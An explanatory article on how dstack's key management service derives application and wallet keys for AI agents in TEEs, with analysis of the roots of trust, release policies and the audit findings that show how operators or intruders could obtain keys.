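# Key derivation services and their roots of trust in dstack and Phala deployments

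## Why an agent's keys come from a service instead of one machine

A key management service (KMS) is a program that holds one secret, the root key, and computes from it the keys that other programs use to encrypt their disks, sign messages and spend money. dstack, an open-source framework for running ordinary software containers inside hardware-protected environments, includes a KMS. Phala, the blockchain project behind dstack, offers dstack hosting as Phala Cloud. Some of the programs that run there are AI agents, in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out, sometimes with money it controls. The appeal is that nobody, including the agent's developer and the owner of the machine, should be able to take the agent's keys. Whether that is true depends largely on the KMS, because it can recompute any key it has issued.

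Suppose a trading agent keeps its funds in an Ethereum account. Anyone who has the account's private key, a long secret number, can move all the funds, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The agent's code doesn't contain this key. Instead, when the agent starts, it calls the dstack function `get_key` with the text `wallet/ethereum` (a "path") and receives a private key. According to dstack's Python documentation, the same path always gives an application the same key, but gives a different application a different key. The agent can therefore crash, restart on another machine and still control its account, without anyone having written the key down. Agent frameworks already use this approach. For example, elizaOS has a plugin that derives Ethereum and Solana keys inside a protected environment.

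### Enclaves, measurements and quotes

An enclave is an environment that the processor protects so that even an operator with full control of the machine's operating system should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single process. Its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and AMD sells an equivalent. In *Dstack*, their paper on the framework, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) prefer CVMs because they suit existing cloud software better. dstack runs each application in its own CVM.

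A remote user also needs to know which code is running, so the hardware takes measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the input changes. Under TDX, one register holds a hash of the first firmware to load, and four others, RTMR0 to RTMR3, can be added to but not reset. To record some data *d*, the machine replaces the register's value *R* with H(*R* ‖ *d*), the hash of the old value followed by the new data, so the final value depends on all the recorded data and its order. According to zkSecurity (2025), which audited parts of dstack that May and June, RTMR0 to RTMR2 cover the operating system as it boots, and dstack writes the application identity and the compose hash to RTMR3 before the machine requests any keys. The application identity (`app_id`) is a 20-byte identifier that survives updates. The compose hash is the SHA-256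 hash of the application's manifest, so it differs for every version.

An attestation quote is a copy of these registers signed by the hardware, plus 64 bytes that the program inside may choose. dstack uses those bytes to tie the quote to a fresh public key, so whoever checks the quote knows the encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. Trust in the signature depends on Intel. Every processor has a provisioning secret in its fuses, and Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), engineers at Intel, explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that the company keeps a copy. Intel uses the copy to compute the processor's identity key and issues a certificate for it. Anyone who accepts a quote therefore trusts Intel to vouch for the chip. This makes Intel a root of trust, which is something that must be honest and intact for all later checks to mean anything. A deployment can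 have several roots of trust.

The keys come from a key derivation function (KDF), which takes a secret and a label and returns a key:

key = KDF(secret, label)

The same inputs always give the same key. Someone who learns one derived key cannot use it to compute the secret or the keys for other labels. But anyone who has the secret can compute all of the keys, since the labels are usually not confidential.

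### Keys sealed to one machine

SGX uses key derivation for sealing. An enclave encrypts its data under a sealing key before writing it to disk, and requests the same key from the processor after a restart. The factory stores a set of random secrets in the processor's fuses, one of which Intel does not know, and the processor derives the sealing key from that secret and the enclave's identity (Intel, 2016). No one can repeat the calculation on another machine. Intel's *Video Series* on SGX warns that a second computer cannot decrypt the data even if it runs the same application.

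The developer chooses what counts as the enclave's identity. The MRENCLAVE policy uses the measurement of the exact code, so a one-line fix produces an enclave that cannot read its predecessor's data. The MRSIGNER policy uses the authority that signed the code, so later versions can read the data, but so can any other enclave with the same signer on the same machine. Intel's simplest sealing function uses MRSIGNER.

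If the trading agent's wallet key is sealed to MRSIGNER, a developer who has the signing key and can run software on the agent's machine could sign a second enclave that unseals the wallet key and prints it. This is a human path, a sequence of steps by which identifiable people could obtain or use the agent's keys. Sealing to MRENCLAVE closes this path, so an attacker would have to break the hardware or find a flaw in the agent's own code. But then the developer cannot fix the agent without cutting it off from its data.

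On current servers, the secret is no longer stored entirely in the chip. A server may have several processors, and an enclave needs the same keys on each of them. Johnson and colleagues describe how the processors generate random platform keys together when the machine is first set up, and each stores a copy in flash memory, encrypted with its own fuse secret. Intel's registration service receives a platform key to certify the machine, but according to Intel's documentation for such servers, that key is not enough to unseal an enclave's data, because sealing also uses a second value unique to the platform.

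Replacing a server's motherboard or processor can make sealed data unrecoverable. On Intel's support forum, a customer, brenzi, reported having sealed data on a rented server with a single Xeon processor. The hosting company replaced a damaged motherboard but kept the processor, and the enclave could no longer decrypt anything. The reply was that even single-processor servers of this type rely on random platform keys, whose encrypted copies had stayed on the old board. The data could not be recovered without a backup of those keys, and even a backup might not have helped, because the sealing key also depends on other platform-specific values. VMware's *Limitations of Virtual Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in vSphere* says that replacing the processor on recent Xeon servers requires an SGX reset, after which sealed data is inaccessible.

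If the trading agent had sealed its only copy of the wallet key on that server, its account would still hold the money, but no one could ever sign a transaction from it again.

### dstack's local key provider

TDX has no sealing function at all, so dstack has to borrow one. The design comes from *Loose SEAL*, a proof of concept developed with Andrew Miller and posted on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research group. It relies on the fact that every processor with TDX also supports SGX. A small SGX enclave runs on the same machine as the CVM and derives keys on its behalf:

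1. The CVM generates a temporary key pair, obtains a quote that contains the public half, and sends the quote to the SGX enclave.
2. The enclave verifies the quote. It then produces a quote of its own and compares the hardware identifiers in the two, to make sure that both come from the same machine.
3. It derives a key from its own SGX sealing key and the CVM's measurements, and encrypts the result to the CVM's public key.
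4. It sends this back with a quote containing a hash of the encrypted key, so that the CVM can tell that nobody has substituted another.

The SGX enclave stores nothing, since it can repeat the derivation whenever the same CVM returns. The arrangement needs direct access to a physical server, because a customer who rents virtual machines from a cloud cannot ensure that the enclave and the CVM run on the same hardware. It also leaves a long-standing weakness of sealing, which is that the host can return an old copy of the encrypted disk and the key will still open it. A trading agent restored from that copy might have no record of yesterday's trades.

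dstack applications can switch on a local key provider of this kind in the manifest, and zkSecurity's auditors found that a CVM without a KMS gets its disk and signing keys from it. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends local keys for development, testing and single-machine deployments, and notes that several CVMs cannot share them. (On Google Cloud and Amazon's Nitro, where Phala also supports a local mode, other security hardware takes the place of SGX.)

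Upgrades are the other difficulty. *Loose SEAL* includes all four RTMRs in the key derivation, and dstack writes the compose hash into RTMR3 before it requests keys. Under this design, a new version of the trading agent gets a new disk key and a new wallet, so the old version would have to transfer the money before it shut down. This is very good protection against a developer who wants to take the keys by substituting different code, but it is a poor way to run software that needs regular repairs.

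### Moving the root of trust into software

Shunfan Zhou and Hang Yin, both of Phala, proposed a solution in 2024 in *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*. They observe that a chip's root of trust measures the code that runs above it and derives keys for that code. Software can do both. A KMS can request a machine's quote, check it, and then send keys derived from the KMS's own root key. The keys then belong to the application rather than to the machine it runs on.

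They give three main reasons. The first is that an application can move between machines, because it gets the same keys on any hardware that passes the check. A failed motherboard therefore only delays it. NEAR One (2026), a developer of the NEAR blockchain, also needed a key "unique to the app and not specific to the TEE" (trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave), and used a network of nodes to provide it. The second is that an application can be upgraded, because the service can give a new version the keys to its predecessor's data if the rules allow it. The third is that the service can cut off a compromised machine, which a root in the chip cannot do. If an attacker extracts a chip's secrets, no update can fix the problem, because the attacker can keep signing quotes as that chip from anywhere.

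The threat model in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a second draft by Zhou and Yin, assumes that someone will sometimes break an enclave, so the protocol is designed to limit the damage. Each machine receives only the keys of the applications it runs. Those keys change at intervals, and the service revokes a machine by no longer sending it new ones, so it can't read what the application writes from then on.

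This kind of rotation suits disks much better than wallets. An Ethereum address is derived from its private key, so a new key means a new, empty account, and a thief who took the old key from a broken enclave can still spend whatever is in the old account. Rotation is a burden even for disks. In the discussion under the first draft, one of the two conceded that an application has to re-encrypt all its stored data, usually interrupting service. Rotation also depends on knowing when to revoke. Zhou and Yin leave the detection of broken enclaves out of their design. A year later, Zhou, Wang and Yin largely do the same, though they offer a few partial methods, such as decoy applications with known secrets.

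The second draft acknowledges that the service is "able to generate any key" and calls it a single point of failure. The draft argues that the service does very little, so reviewers can check its code thoroughly, and that it takes deployment requests only from a blockchain, which leaves attackers few ways in. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about bugs, but it offers much less reassurance about the people who decide which code may run as the service, or who may change the rules by which it hands out keys.

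Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain whose rules and changes anyone can inspect, control who may receive keys. A contract lists the approved builds of the KMS, and every change in who may receive keys has to begin on the blockchain, so a deployer cannot, for example, swap in malicious code for an hour and then remove the evidence. The design is called "decentralized" for this reason and because, in the first draft, several independent nodes share the root key and none holds all of it. As of 24 September 2024, Phala's own network had 11 key-holding nodes serving about 39,570 enclave machines. It used contracts and enclaves but did not yet split the key, and keys were rotated only by hand in an emergency.

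Commenters on the first draft doubted that this was a new root of trust. One from Oasis, a blockchain project with a similar system, pointed out that the root of each quote is still Intel's key. Another observed that once the service has sent a key to an application, the key's safety depends on the hardware of the machine running that application. The authors agreed that the name could mislead. One wrote that they could replace the chip for sealing data but not for identifying genuine hardware. Phala's documentation still uses the name.

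The objection also applies to the service. Zhou, Wang and Yin write that they rely on enclaves only to measure the KMS code, not for the keys' basic security. That could be true of a version that splits the root key. But in the simpler version they also built, every node keeps a complete copy, and they acknowledge that breaking into one node would expose it. The root key's security therefore still depends on a chip, and an attacker now has far more to gain by breaking it.

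The trading agent gets its wallet through a KMS. Its CVM boots, obtains a quote, and opens an encrypted connection to the KMS, on which each side verifies the other's quote. The KMS checks that the hardware is genuine and that the measurements are on its approved list, which some deployments keep in a smart contract. If both checks pass, the KMS derives the application's keys and sends them to the CVM, where a helper program answers the agent's request for `wallet/ethereum`. The rule the KMS uses to decide whether to send the keys is its release policy. Most ways for a person to reach an agent's keys involve either that policy or the root key.

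### Five questions to ask of a key service

Deployments of dstack and related systems differ mainly in who controls these two things. Five questions show how they differ, with the local key provider as the baseline.

1. Who can get the keys released to different code? With the local provider nobody can, because different code gets different keys. A KMS that supports upgrades must allow it to someone.
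2. Who can read the root key? Under local sealing it comes from the hardware of one machine, and no person ever handles it. A KMS generates its root key in software and has to keep it somewhere, often in more than one place.
3. Who can replace the service? Whoever can put a modified KMS in charge of the same root key can have it ignore the release policy. Even the local provider is exposed here if it seals its secrets to a signer, since the signer could then issue a new version.
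4. What happens if the operator disappears? A sealed agent lasts as long as its machine. An agent that depends on a KMS may keep running for a while and then fail to get its keys back at the next restart.
5. What can outsiders see? A quote shows which code is running now. It does not show which code had the keys last week, or whether someone has computed them elsewhere, and for the first of these an outsider needs a public record of every approval.

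## How dstack turns an application identity into keys

The KMS derives a signing key for the trading agent from the root key, and a helper program in the agent's CVM derives the wallet key from that signing key. The wallet's safety therefore depends on how the root key is created and how many copies of it exist.

### Creating and copying the root key

The "root key" of a dstack KMS is two private keys. dstack's *Nitro-KMS Walkthrough*, a guide in the project's repository, lists them as the files `root-ca.key` and `root-k256.key`. The KMS uses the first for certificates, disk keys and environment keys. It uses the second for signing keys on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Ethereum accounts use, so a thief could take the agent's money with the second file alone.

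The KMS generates both keys when an operator sets up its first node. dstack's deployment guide describes the procedure for servers that the operator owns. The KMS runs in a CVM and checks with an authorization server, a separate program that approves or rejects KMS builds and applications. The operator reads the new KMS's measurement and adds it to the authorization server's list, because an empty list blocks every KMS. The operator opens a web page on the node, clicks "Bootstrap" and enters a domain name. The node generates the keys and displays its public key with a quote. According to Phala's *API Reference*, the set-up page uses unencrypted HTTP, and a final call to `/finish` restarts the KMS in a mode that accepts only attested connections.

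A person therefore starts the process but shouldn't see either private key, as long as the node is a genuine enclave running the published code. The node's quote is the evidence that it is. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide on the Flashbots forum, explains that the KMS contract keeps the first node's quote so that anyone can check it later. No later quote could replace it, because a quote from a node that starts next year can show which code that node is running, but not that nobody copied the root key when it was made. dstack also has a development mode in which the KMS runs directly on the host, and the deployment guide warns that this mode has no security guarantees. Moving a root key created in that mode into an enclave would not undo any copying that had already happened.

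The KMS stores its root keys on an encrypted disk so that they survive a restart, but it cannot supply the key to that disk itself. On Google Cloud, an emulated security chip releases the disk key. For other CVMs that start without a KMS, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) names only one source of keys, the local SGX provider. A KMS that relies on this provider depends on the same kind of hardware sealing that its applications avoid by using the KMS, and a failed motherboard could make its root keys unreadable.

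The remedy is to run several nodes. In the method that Zhou and colleagues call "simple duplication", the first node gives every later node a full copy of the root key. The deployment guide sets out the exchange:

1. The new node starts without root keys and fetches a temporary certificate from the existing node.
2. It makes a certificate of its own that contains a fresh quote.
3. It connects to the existing node with this certificate and requests the root keys.
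4. The existing node verifies the quote and asks its authorization server whether a KMS with those measurements is acceptable.
5. If the answer is yes, it sends both root keys, and the two nodes then derive identical keys for every application.

The new node must also have the existing node's measurement on its own list. Otherwise an impostor could supply root keys it already knew and then compute every key the new node issued.

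The root key survives as long as one node does. But each extra node adds a complete copy to protect, and the exchange is only as safe as the check in step 4. pbeza reported that a configuration setting can turn the quote check off, but this finding came from an AI-run audit at NEAR One and no person had confirmed it. Phala's glossary lists a split root key, the alternative to full copies, as planned.

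### Four keys for each application

dstack derives keys with HKDF, a standard function built on HMAC, which is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. For a 32-byte key, HKDF needs two steps:

PRK = HMAC(salt, secret)

key = HMAC(PRK, context ‖ 1)

The salt is a fixed value that need not be secret. The first step turns the parent secret into a uniform intermediate key, PRK. The second step mixes in the context, a public string that identifies the new key's purpose. The 1 is a counter that matters only for longer outputs.

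An application has four keys at this level:

| Key | Parent | Identifiers and label in the context | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application certificate key | `root-ca.key` | `app_id` | Issuing the application's TLS certificates |
| Disk key | `root-ca.key` | `app_id`, `instance_id`, `"app-disk-crypt-key"` | Encrypting the data disk |
| Environment key | `root-ca.key` | `app_id`, `"env-encrypt-key"` | Decrypting settings sent by the developer |
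| Signing key | `root-k256.key` | `app_id` | Deriving wallets and signing |

The *Nitro-KMS Walkthrough* gives the last three formulas, and Zhou and colleagues describe the first. Neither source gives the text labels for the certificate key and the signing key, but a third-party description of the code lists the labels as `app-ca` and `app-key`. The certificate key needs some label because it has the same parent and identifier as the environment key, so only a different label can make the two keys different.

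Descriptions of dstack differ on which keys depend on `instance_id`, the identifier that distinguishes one running copy of an application from another. Some third-party summaries list it as an input to the environment key and the signing key, while the project's walkthrough and the paper list it only for the disk key. zkSecurity's account of how developers use the environment key supports the walkthrough and the paper. A developer encrypts settings before the CVM starts, with a public key that the KMS looks up by `app_id` alone, which wouldn't work if the key depended on a particular instance.

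dstack calculates the instance identifier from a random seed:

instance_id = first 20 bytes of SHA-256(seed ‖ app_id)

The host stores the seed in a file alongside the application's other settings. If the trading agent moves to a new machine and the file moves with it, the agent can still open its disk. If the developer starts a second copy with a new seed, that copy gets a different disk key but the same signing key, and therefore the same wallet. An attacker who breaks into either machine can take all the money in it. If the developer sets `no_instance_id` in the manifest, the identifier is empty and all copies also share a disk key.

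The environment key is for secret settings that the developer doesn't want to write into the manifest, such as the agent's password for an exchange. The developer's deployment tool requests the application's public encryption key from the KMS, which sends it with a signature. The tool then generates a temporary key pair, combines its private half with the application's public key to get a shared secret, and uses that secret to encrypt the settings. The host stores the encrypted file but can't read it, provided the developer checks the KMS's signature, as dstack's JavaScript documentation advises. Without that check, the host could substitute its own public key and decrypt the settings.

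A valid signature doesn't stop the host from replacing the file. Anyone can get the public key, so the host can encrypt settings it chose itself, and zkSecurity found nothing in the system that would reject them. The manifest lists the setting names that the application accepts, which limits what the host can change. If one of those settings were the address where the trading agent sends its profits, the host could redirect the profits without learning a key. In response to the audit, dstack's developers expanded the documentation and said they planned to add authentication.

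### One boot of the trading agent

The KMS sends these keys only after the agent's CVM has recorded what it is about to run. zkSecurity traced the sequence through the code:

1. The host starts the CVM, and the measurement registers record the firmware and the operating system.
2. The CVM copies its configuration files from a folder that it shares with the host. The files include the manifest and a file with the `app_id` and the instance seed. The CVM fills in any missing identifiers and computes the compose hash.
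3. It adds five events to RTMR3, always in the same order: `system-preparing`, `app-id`, `compose-hash`, `instance-id` and `boot-mr-done`.
4. It generates a fresh TLS key pair and obtains a quote that contains a hash of the public half. It puts the quote and a log of the events into a certificate, then connects to the KMS.
5. The KMS verifies the quote and the log, and applies its release policy.
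6. If the policy allows it, the KMS derives the keys and sends them over the connection. The CVM writes them to a file, unlocks its data disk (or formats it on the first boot) and records a `system-ready` event.
7. The CVM decrypts the developer's settings, runs the manifest's pre-launch script if there is one, and starts the agent's containers.

In step 5, the KMS needs both the quote and the log because RTMR3 contains only a single hash. The KMS recomputes the register from the logged events. If the result matches the value the hardware signed, the log is accurate, and the KMS can rely on the `app_id` and compose hash in it.

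How the KMS uses those two values depends on the deployment. In Phala's on-chain mode, the KMS reads a smart contract that belongs to the application. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, the contract must list the compose hash and must either list the machine's device identifier or allow any device. Lit Protocol, which uses Phala's KMS in production, says the KMS also checks the operating system image against a shared list. Deployments can instead use a simpler authorization server that reads its rules from a configuration file.

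zkSecurity pointed out that dstack does not measure all of the files in step 2. One of the unmeasured files contains the address of the KMS, which the host chooses. dstack's developers replied by documenting why they considered it unnecessary to measure the others. If a host did manage to connect the agent to a KMS with a different root key, the agent would get a different wallet, and the owner of that root key could empty it. An agent that already had money would find itself with an unfamiliar address and a disk it couldn't open. A brand-new agent would have nothing to compare, so its backers have good reason to check where its keys came from before they send it any funds.

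### From the signing key to a wallet

Once the agent is running, it calls `getKey` with the path `wallet/ethereum` (the Python version of the function is `get_key`). The guest agent, a helper program in the CVM that shouldn't be confused with the AI agent, derives the key from the signing key that arrived at boot. The calculation from root to wallet has three steps:

signing key = HKDF(root-k256, app_id)

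derived key = HKDF(signing key, "wallet/ethereum")

account key = SHA-256(derived key)

The KMS does the first step and the guest agent does the second. The current Ethereum helper in dstack's JavaScript library does the third, hashing the derived key before it creates an account. An older helper skips the hash and remains available only for migration. The two helpers give different addresses, so a developer who switches helpers without moving the funds will find an empty account.

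None of the three steps needs an enclave, so a person with a copy of `root-k256.key` could run them on a laptop and then spend the agent's money without contacting the KMS. No approval would appear on a blockchain, and the only visible sign would be the theft itself. A person who stole only the agent's signing key could run the last two steps, which would expose all of this agent's wallets but nobody else's.

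`getKey` also takes an optional second argument called "purpose". It doesn't affect the key, which Phala's documentation says depends only on the path. So `wallet/ethereum` gives the same wallet whether the purpose is `mainnet` or `testnet`, and a developer who wants separate wallets has to use separate paths. In the documentation, the manifest gives a container access to `getKey` by connecting it to the guest agent's socket, a local communication channel. If the manifest connects two containers, either can request the trading wallet. A flaw in a minor logging component could then do as much damage as a flaw in the agent.

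### Tracing a key back to the root

`getKey` returns the key with a signature chain that lets an outsider check where the key came from. The application's signing key signs the derived public key together with the purpose, and the root signing key signs the application's public key. The KMS makes the root signature at boot and delivers it with the keys.

An investor who wants to check the trading agent verifies the first signature, which leads to the application's public key, and then the second, which leads to the root public key. Zhou and colleagues list the root public key and the KMS's image hash as the values to check against the KMS contract. If the root public key matches, the investor can examine the first node's quote in the contract and compare the measured program with the published source code.

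dstack's JavaScript documentation says that the chain proves the key came from a genuine enclave. This is too strong. The signatures prove that somebody with the root key vouched for the application's key, and a thief with a copy of `root-k256.key` could make signatures that are just as valid. The link to an enclave comes from the first node's quote, and it holds only if every node that later received a copy has kept it secret.

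Because of the SHA-256 step, a valid chain doesn't show the investor that the agent controls a particular Ethereum address. Let *k* be the derived key and *G* the standard starting point on the elliptic curve. The chain certifies the public key *kG*, but the Ethereum account uses the private key SHA-256(*k*), whose public key is SHA-256(*k*)·*G*. Nobody can calculate the second public key from the first without knowing *k*. The agent could sign the address with *k* to link it to the chain. It could also request a new quote and include the 20-byte address in the 64 bytes that programs may fill. *Verifying TEE Applications* recommends a quote of this kind for newly generated public keys.

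The signing key stays the same when the code changes, so a chain issued to last year's version still verifies. The investor therefore needs a new quote to learn what code the agent is running today.

### Where the application identity comes from

According to zkSecurity, `app_id` is by default the first 20 bytes of the SHA-256 hash of the manifest at first deployment. The CVM calculates it if the instance file has none, and uses the stored value from then on. Zhou and colleagues describe the identifier as a hash of the application's code and configuration, which is accurate only until the first update, because the trading agent then keeps the `app_id` calculated from its original manifest.

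In on-chain mode, the developer first registers the application, which creates the application contract (DstackApp in the code) and produces an App ID. According to dstack's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that work on the project, the developer then adds the application's compose hash to the approved list before deploying with the App ID. The App ID is very probably the contract's own address. Both are 20 bytes long, and the example App ID in the deployment guide mixes capital and small letters the way Ethereum software does for addresses. This would also explain how a KMS given only an `app_id` can find the right contract to read. An App ID that is a contract address does not depend on any version of the code, including the first.

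Neither method prevents someone from entering another application's identity. In the self-hosted dashboard, the deployer types the App ID into a form, and anyone who controls a host can edit the instance file directly. An attacker could write a program that prints its keys and deploy it under the trading agent's `app_id`. The CVM would record that identifier in RTMR3, and the hardware would sign a valid quote. The compose hash would be the only evidence of the substitution available to the KMS, so whether the attacker gets the wallet depends on whether the release policy checks that hash against the `app_id`.

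### An update under two designs

dstack could have made the code itself part of the key. In their 2024 draft, Zhou and Yin proposed this formula for the key that protects stored data:

SealingKey_epoch = KDF(RootKey, (deployer_id, app_hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

`deployer_id` identifies whoever deployed the application, and `app_hash` identifies its code. The nonce is an additional input, and "seal" labels the key's use. The epoch is a number that the service increases to replace the key.

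Suppose the trading agent's developer fixes a bug, changing the agent's hash from *h*₁ to *h*₂. If the draft's rule applied to every key the agent uses, the update would replace *h*₁ with *h*₂ in the formula. Zhou and Yin describe this as a special kind of key rotation. As under *Loose SEAL*, the new version would start with a new disk key and an empty wallet, and would depend on the old version to transfer its money and data.

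If the bug had already crashed the old version, that version could not hand over its keys. The service could still recompute the keys for *h*₁, but it would then need a release policy, a rule for which new version may have which old keys. Code-bound keys in a KMS therefore give weaker protection than keys sealed to one machine, because a new version doesn't get the old keys automatically but the service can still hand them over.

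Under dstack's actual design, the new version starts with the same `app_id` and a log that contains *h*₂. If the policy accepts *h*₂, the KMS repeats the same calculation as before:

signing key = HKDF(root-k256, app_id)

The compose hash is not an input to key derivation, so an agent keeps its wallet after an upgrade. It can also open its old disk as long as it keeps its instance identifier. This works even if the old version crashed, because the new version needs nothing from it. Developers will find this much more convenient than keys that change with the compose hash, and it may be the only practical choice for a wallet with a published address.

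Suppose the new version is malicious and sends its keys to its author. With a stable identity, the author gets the agent's money as soon as the policy accepts the new hash, whereas code-bound keys with no rule for passing on old ones would give the author only an empty wallet. Because the derivation no longer separates one version from another, only the policy can prevent a malicious version from getting the agent's keys. Depending on the deployment, the service's operator or the owner of a contract may control that policy.

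zkSecurity found a case where the policy did none of it. The test set-up in dstack's introductory instructions included a KMS that returned an application's original keys whatever its compose hash was. Anyone who controlled the host could add a pre-launch script to the manifest. The script would run with full privileges inside the CVM before the application started, so it could read the keys and send them out over the network. The measurements would correctly show a changed manifest, and the quote would pass, because this KMS never compared the compose hash with anything. The auditors rated the problem as medium severity and recommended that the default set-up require a policy. dstack's developers extended the documentation instead.

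Even a strict policy can check only what the compose hash covers. The manifest usually names the container images that hold the program instead of including them. According to Phala's guide to the on-chain mode, changing an image's version tag also changes the compose hash, and so requires a new approval. But whoever controls the image registry can point a tag such as `latest` at a different program without editing the manifest. zkSecurity found that the CVM would download the new program at its next boot and still produce a valid quote with the approved hash. Code-bound keys would have the same weakness if their hash covered only the manifest. Naming each image by its own hash fixes this, and dstack's developers agreed to make it mandatory for production deployments.

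A stable identity also means that correcting a mistake in the policy doesn't undo its effects. If a malicious version of the trading agent is approved for even one hour, it can copy the wallet key. The developer can then withdraw the approval and restore the good version, but the good version will receive the same key, and the author of the malicious one will still have a copy. The developer has to move the money to a wallet with a different path before the thief spends it. If the malicious version also copied the signing key, the thief can derive the key for every path the agent will ever use, so the developer has to move the money to an application with a new identity.

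## Services whose operator decides which code gets keys

An agent on Phala Cloud gets its keys from a service called Cloud KMS unless its developer chooses otherwise. The `--kms` option in Phala's command-line tool defaults to `phala`, and the alternatives are Ethereum and Base, a cheaper blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. Phala explains in *Cloud vs Onchain KMS* that the KMS software and its hardware checks are the same in every case, and that only control of the release policy differs. A smart contract holds the policy if the developer picks a blockchain, while Phala holds it under Cloud KMS.

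### What the developer's account can do

Suppose the trading agent's developer wants to release a bug fix. The developer's tool identifies itself with an API key, a secret string tied to the account, and sends the new container configuration to the servers that run Phala's hosting service. Phala's comparison of the two arrangements describes an update under Cloud KMS as a direct API call. The CVM restarts with the new code and receives the same keys as before. The developer signs no transaction, and nobody outside Phala has to approve the change.

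This makes the API key almost as valuable as the wallet key. A thief who had it could take the agent's money in four steps:

1. Download the agent's current configuration through the API.
2. Add a small container that requests `wallet/ethereum` from the guest agent and sends the answer to an outside address.
3. Submit the result as an update.
4. Wait for the CVM to restart, then spend the money.

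The developer could do the same on purpose, and neither of them would have to break an enclave. The hardware would correctly report a new compose hash, and Cloud KMS would release the keys because the update came from the right account.

The theft would leave a record, but not a public one. According to Phala's API reference, each application has a revision history that lists the compose hash, the type of operation and the user for each deployment. Phala can retrieve the last stored configuration even after a customer deletes the CVM, so that its administrators can audit past deployments. With Phala's help, an investigator could probably find the malicious configuration and the account that submitted it. An investor in the agent would have to get the evidence from Phala or the developer.

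### What Phala can do

Phala can also release the keys without the developer's involvement. It acknowledges that it can update the policies, and that they could change if its systems were "compromised or pressured". An employee or intruder with access to the policy could approve a configuration the developer had never seen and start it on another server under the agent's `app_id`. Cloud KMS would then send the agent's signing key to the new CVM. The real agent would keep running on its own machine with its usual compose hash, so the developer would have no reason to suspect anything.

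This path might leave no entry in the revision history, because someone who can edit the policy directly doesn't need to submit an update through the API. Any trace would be in Phala's internal logs, which an insider might be able to alter. Lit Protocol describes a provider's backend in this position as "one trusted party". If a contract held the policy instead, an intruder in the backend could still submit the malicious configuration, but the KMS would find no approval for it.

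Phala still has less access than an ordinary cloud company, whose administrators can usually read a customer's memory directly. A technician who controls the agent's server but has no access to the policy or the developer's account can change the manifest, but this changes the compose hash, and Cloud KMS should refuse the new hash. The enclave therefore reduces the number of people who could take the keys.

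A safeguard added after the zkSecurity audit has the same limit. A developer can now put the hash of a secret "launch token" in the manifest, and a CVM without the matching token fails to boot. Phala notes that both it and the server's operator can read the token, so the token protects only against outsiders who have a copy of the public manifest.

Outsiders can check very little. Phala's API returns an application's quotes and event logs only while its CVM is running, and only if the developer has opted to make them public. An investor who fetched a quote every hour would notice if the trading agent's own CVM ran different code for more than an hour. But the investor wouldn't see a second CVM that ran elsewhere under the same identity for ten minutes. Only the KMS and whoever started that second CVM would receive its quote.

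### A list of approved hashes in a file

Developers who run dstack on their own servers can set up the same arrangement with `auth-simple`, an authorization server that reads its rules from a JSON file. dstack's README recommends it for production systems that don't use a blockchain. When the trading agent boots, the KMS sends the agent's measurements to this server, which approves the request if all of the following are true:

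- The machine's security status is "UpToDate", meaning that it has Intel's current security fixes.
- The operating system image is on the approved list.
- The file has an entry for the agent's `app_id`.
- That entry contains the agent's compose hash.
- That entry also lists the machine, unless it allows any device.

The server rereads the file at every request, so an operator can approve an urgent fix by adding one line, without restarting anything. This also makes key theft easy to hide. The operator could write a manifest that leaks the agent's keys, add its hash to the file, boot it under the agent's `app_id`, and delete the hash a few minutes later, leaving the file exactly as it was. Server logs or a version-control system might preserve the change, but the operator usually controls those too.

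A quote from the KMS wouldn't reveal the change either. dstack's deployment guide has the operator run `auth-simple` on their own infrastructure, outside the CVM, so no hardware measures the server or its file. An investor could confirm that the KMS was running the published code, but not which rules it was applying.

The connection between the KMS and the authorization server is another weak point. The guide's example address for the server uses unencrypted HTTP, and the reply shown in the README contains a yes or no, a reason and an identifier for dstack's gateway, but no signature. In a deployment that copied the example, anyone who could alter traffic between the two programs could change a refusal into an approval without editing the file.

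Two other lists in the file affect every agent the service supports. One contains the approved operating system images. dstack's development image has command shells and remote login, which the production image leaves out. If an operator approved the development image, someone could start the trading agent's unmodified manifest on it, log in and read the keys. The compose hash would not change, and only the operating system measurements would differ.

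The other list contains the approved builds of the KMS itself. When a new KMS node joins, an existing node sends it both root keys if the authorization server accepts the new node's measurement. An operator could write a KMS that prints its root keys, add its measurement to the file and start it as a new node. The operator could then compute the wallet key of every agent that uses the service, including agents that join later. The operator would still have the root keys after deleting the entry.

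dstack also allows operators to write their own authorization server, as long as it answers the same requests. A more careful operator could use one that needs two people's approval or publishes each decision. But outsiders would still need evidence that this server, and not a more permissive one, was answering the KMS.

### A key service with no policy

An operator can also run a KMS with no release policy, like the one in dstack's test set-up that ignored compose hashes. According to zkSecurity, a malicious pre-launch script could leak an application's keys from the CVM by printing them to an error log, sending them through the command that dstack uses to report boot progress to the host, or opening a network connection. The auditors suggested making a release policy mandatory and limiting what a pre-launch script may do and the privileges it runs with.

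In the test set-up, a malicious host didn't need the script, because the KMS ran as an ordinary program on the host, which could have read the root key from its memory. The finding matters more for an operator who moves the KMS into an enclave but forgets the policy. The host could then no longer reach the root key, but the KMS would still send the trading agent's keys to any manifest with the right `app_id`. The current deployment guide requires an authorization server for production, which should prevent this mistake, but an operator could still deliberately approve a malicious manifest, with the same result.

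### What the auditors covered

Phala hired zkSecurity to review dstack, and two consultants did so from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They examined the libraries that create attested connections, the guest agent, a set-up tool that handles disk encryption, and the files that build the operating system images. The KMS program, dstack-kms, was not among these components. The auditors came across the missing policy while studying other components. They wrote that they had overlooked some of the KMS's interactions and recommended auditing the KMS separately.

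They reported 14 findings: one high, seven medium, four low and two informational. Some of these concern the settings file, unmeasured configuration and container images, which affect what an agent does with its keys. The following bear on whether a host can get into the CVM, or get keys from a KMS that checks quotes with the same code:

| Finding | Rating | What an attacker might have gained | Phala's response |
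|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware build trusted the host's virtual machine manager | High | A weaker barrier between host and CVM | Changed the build |
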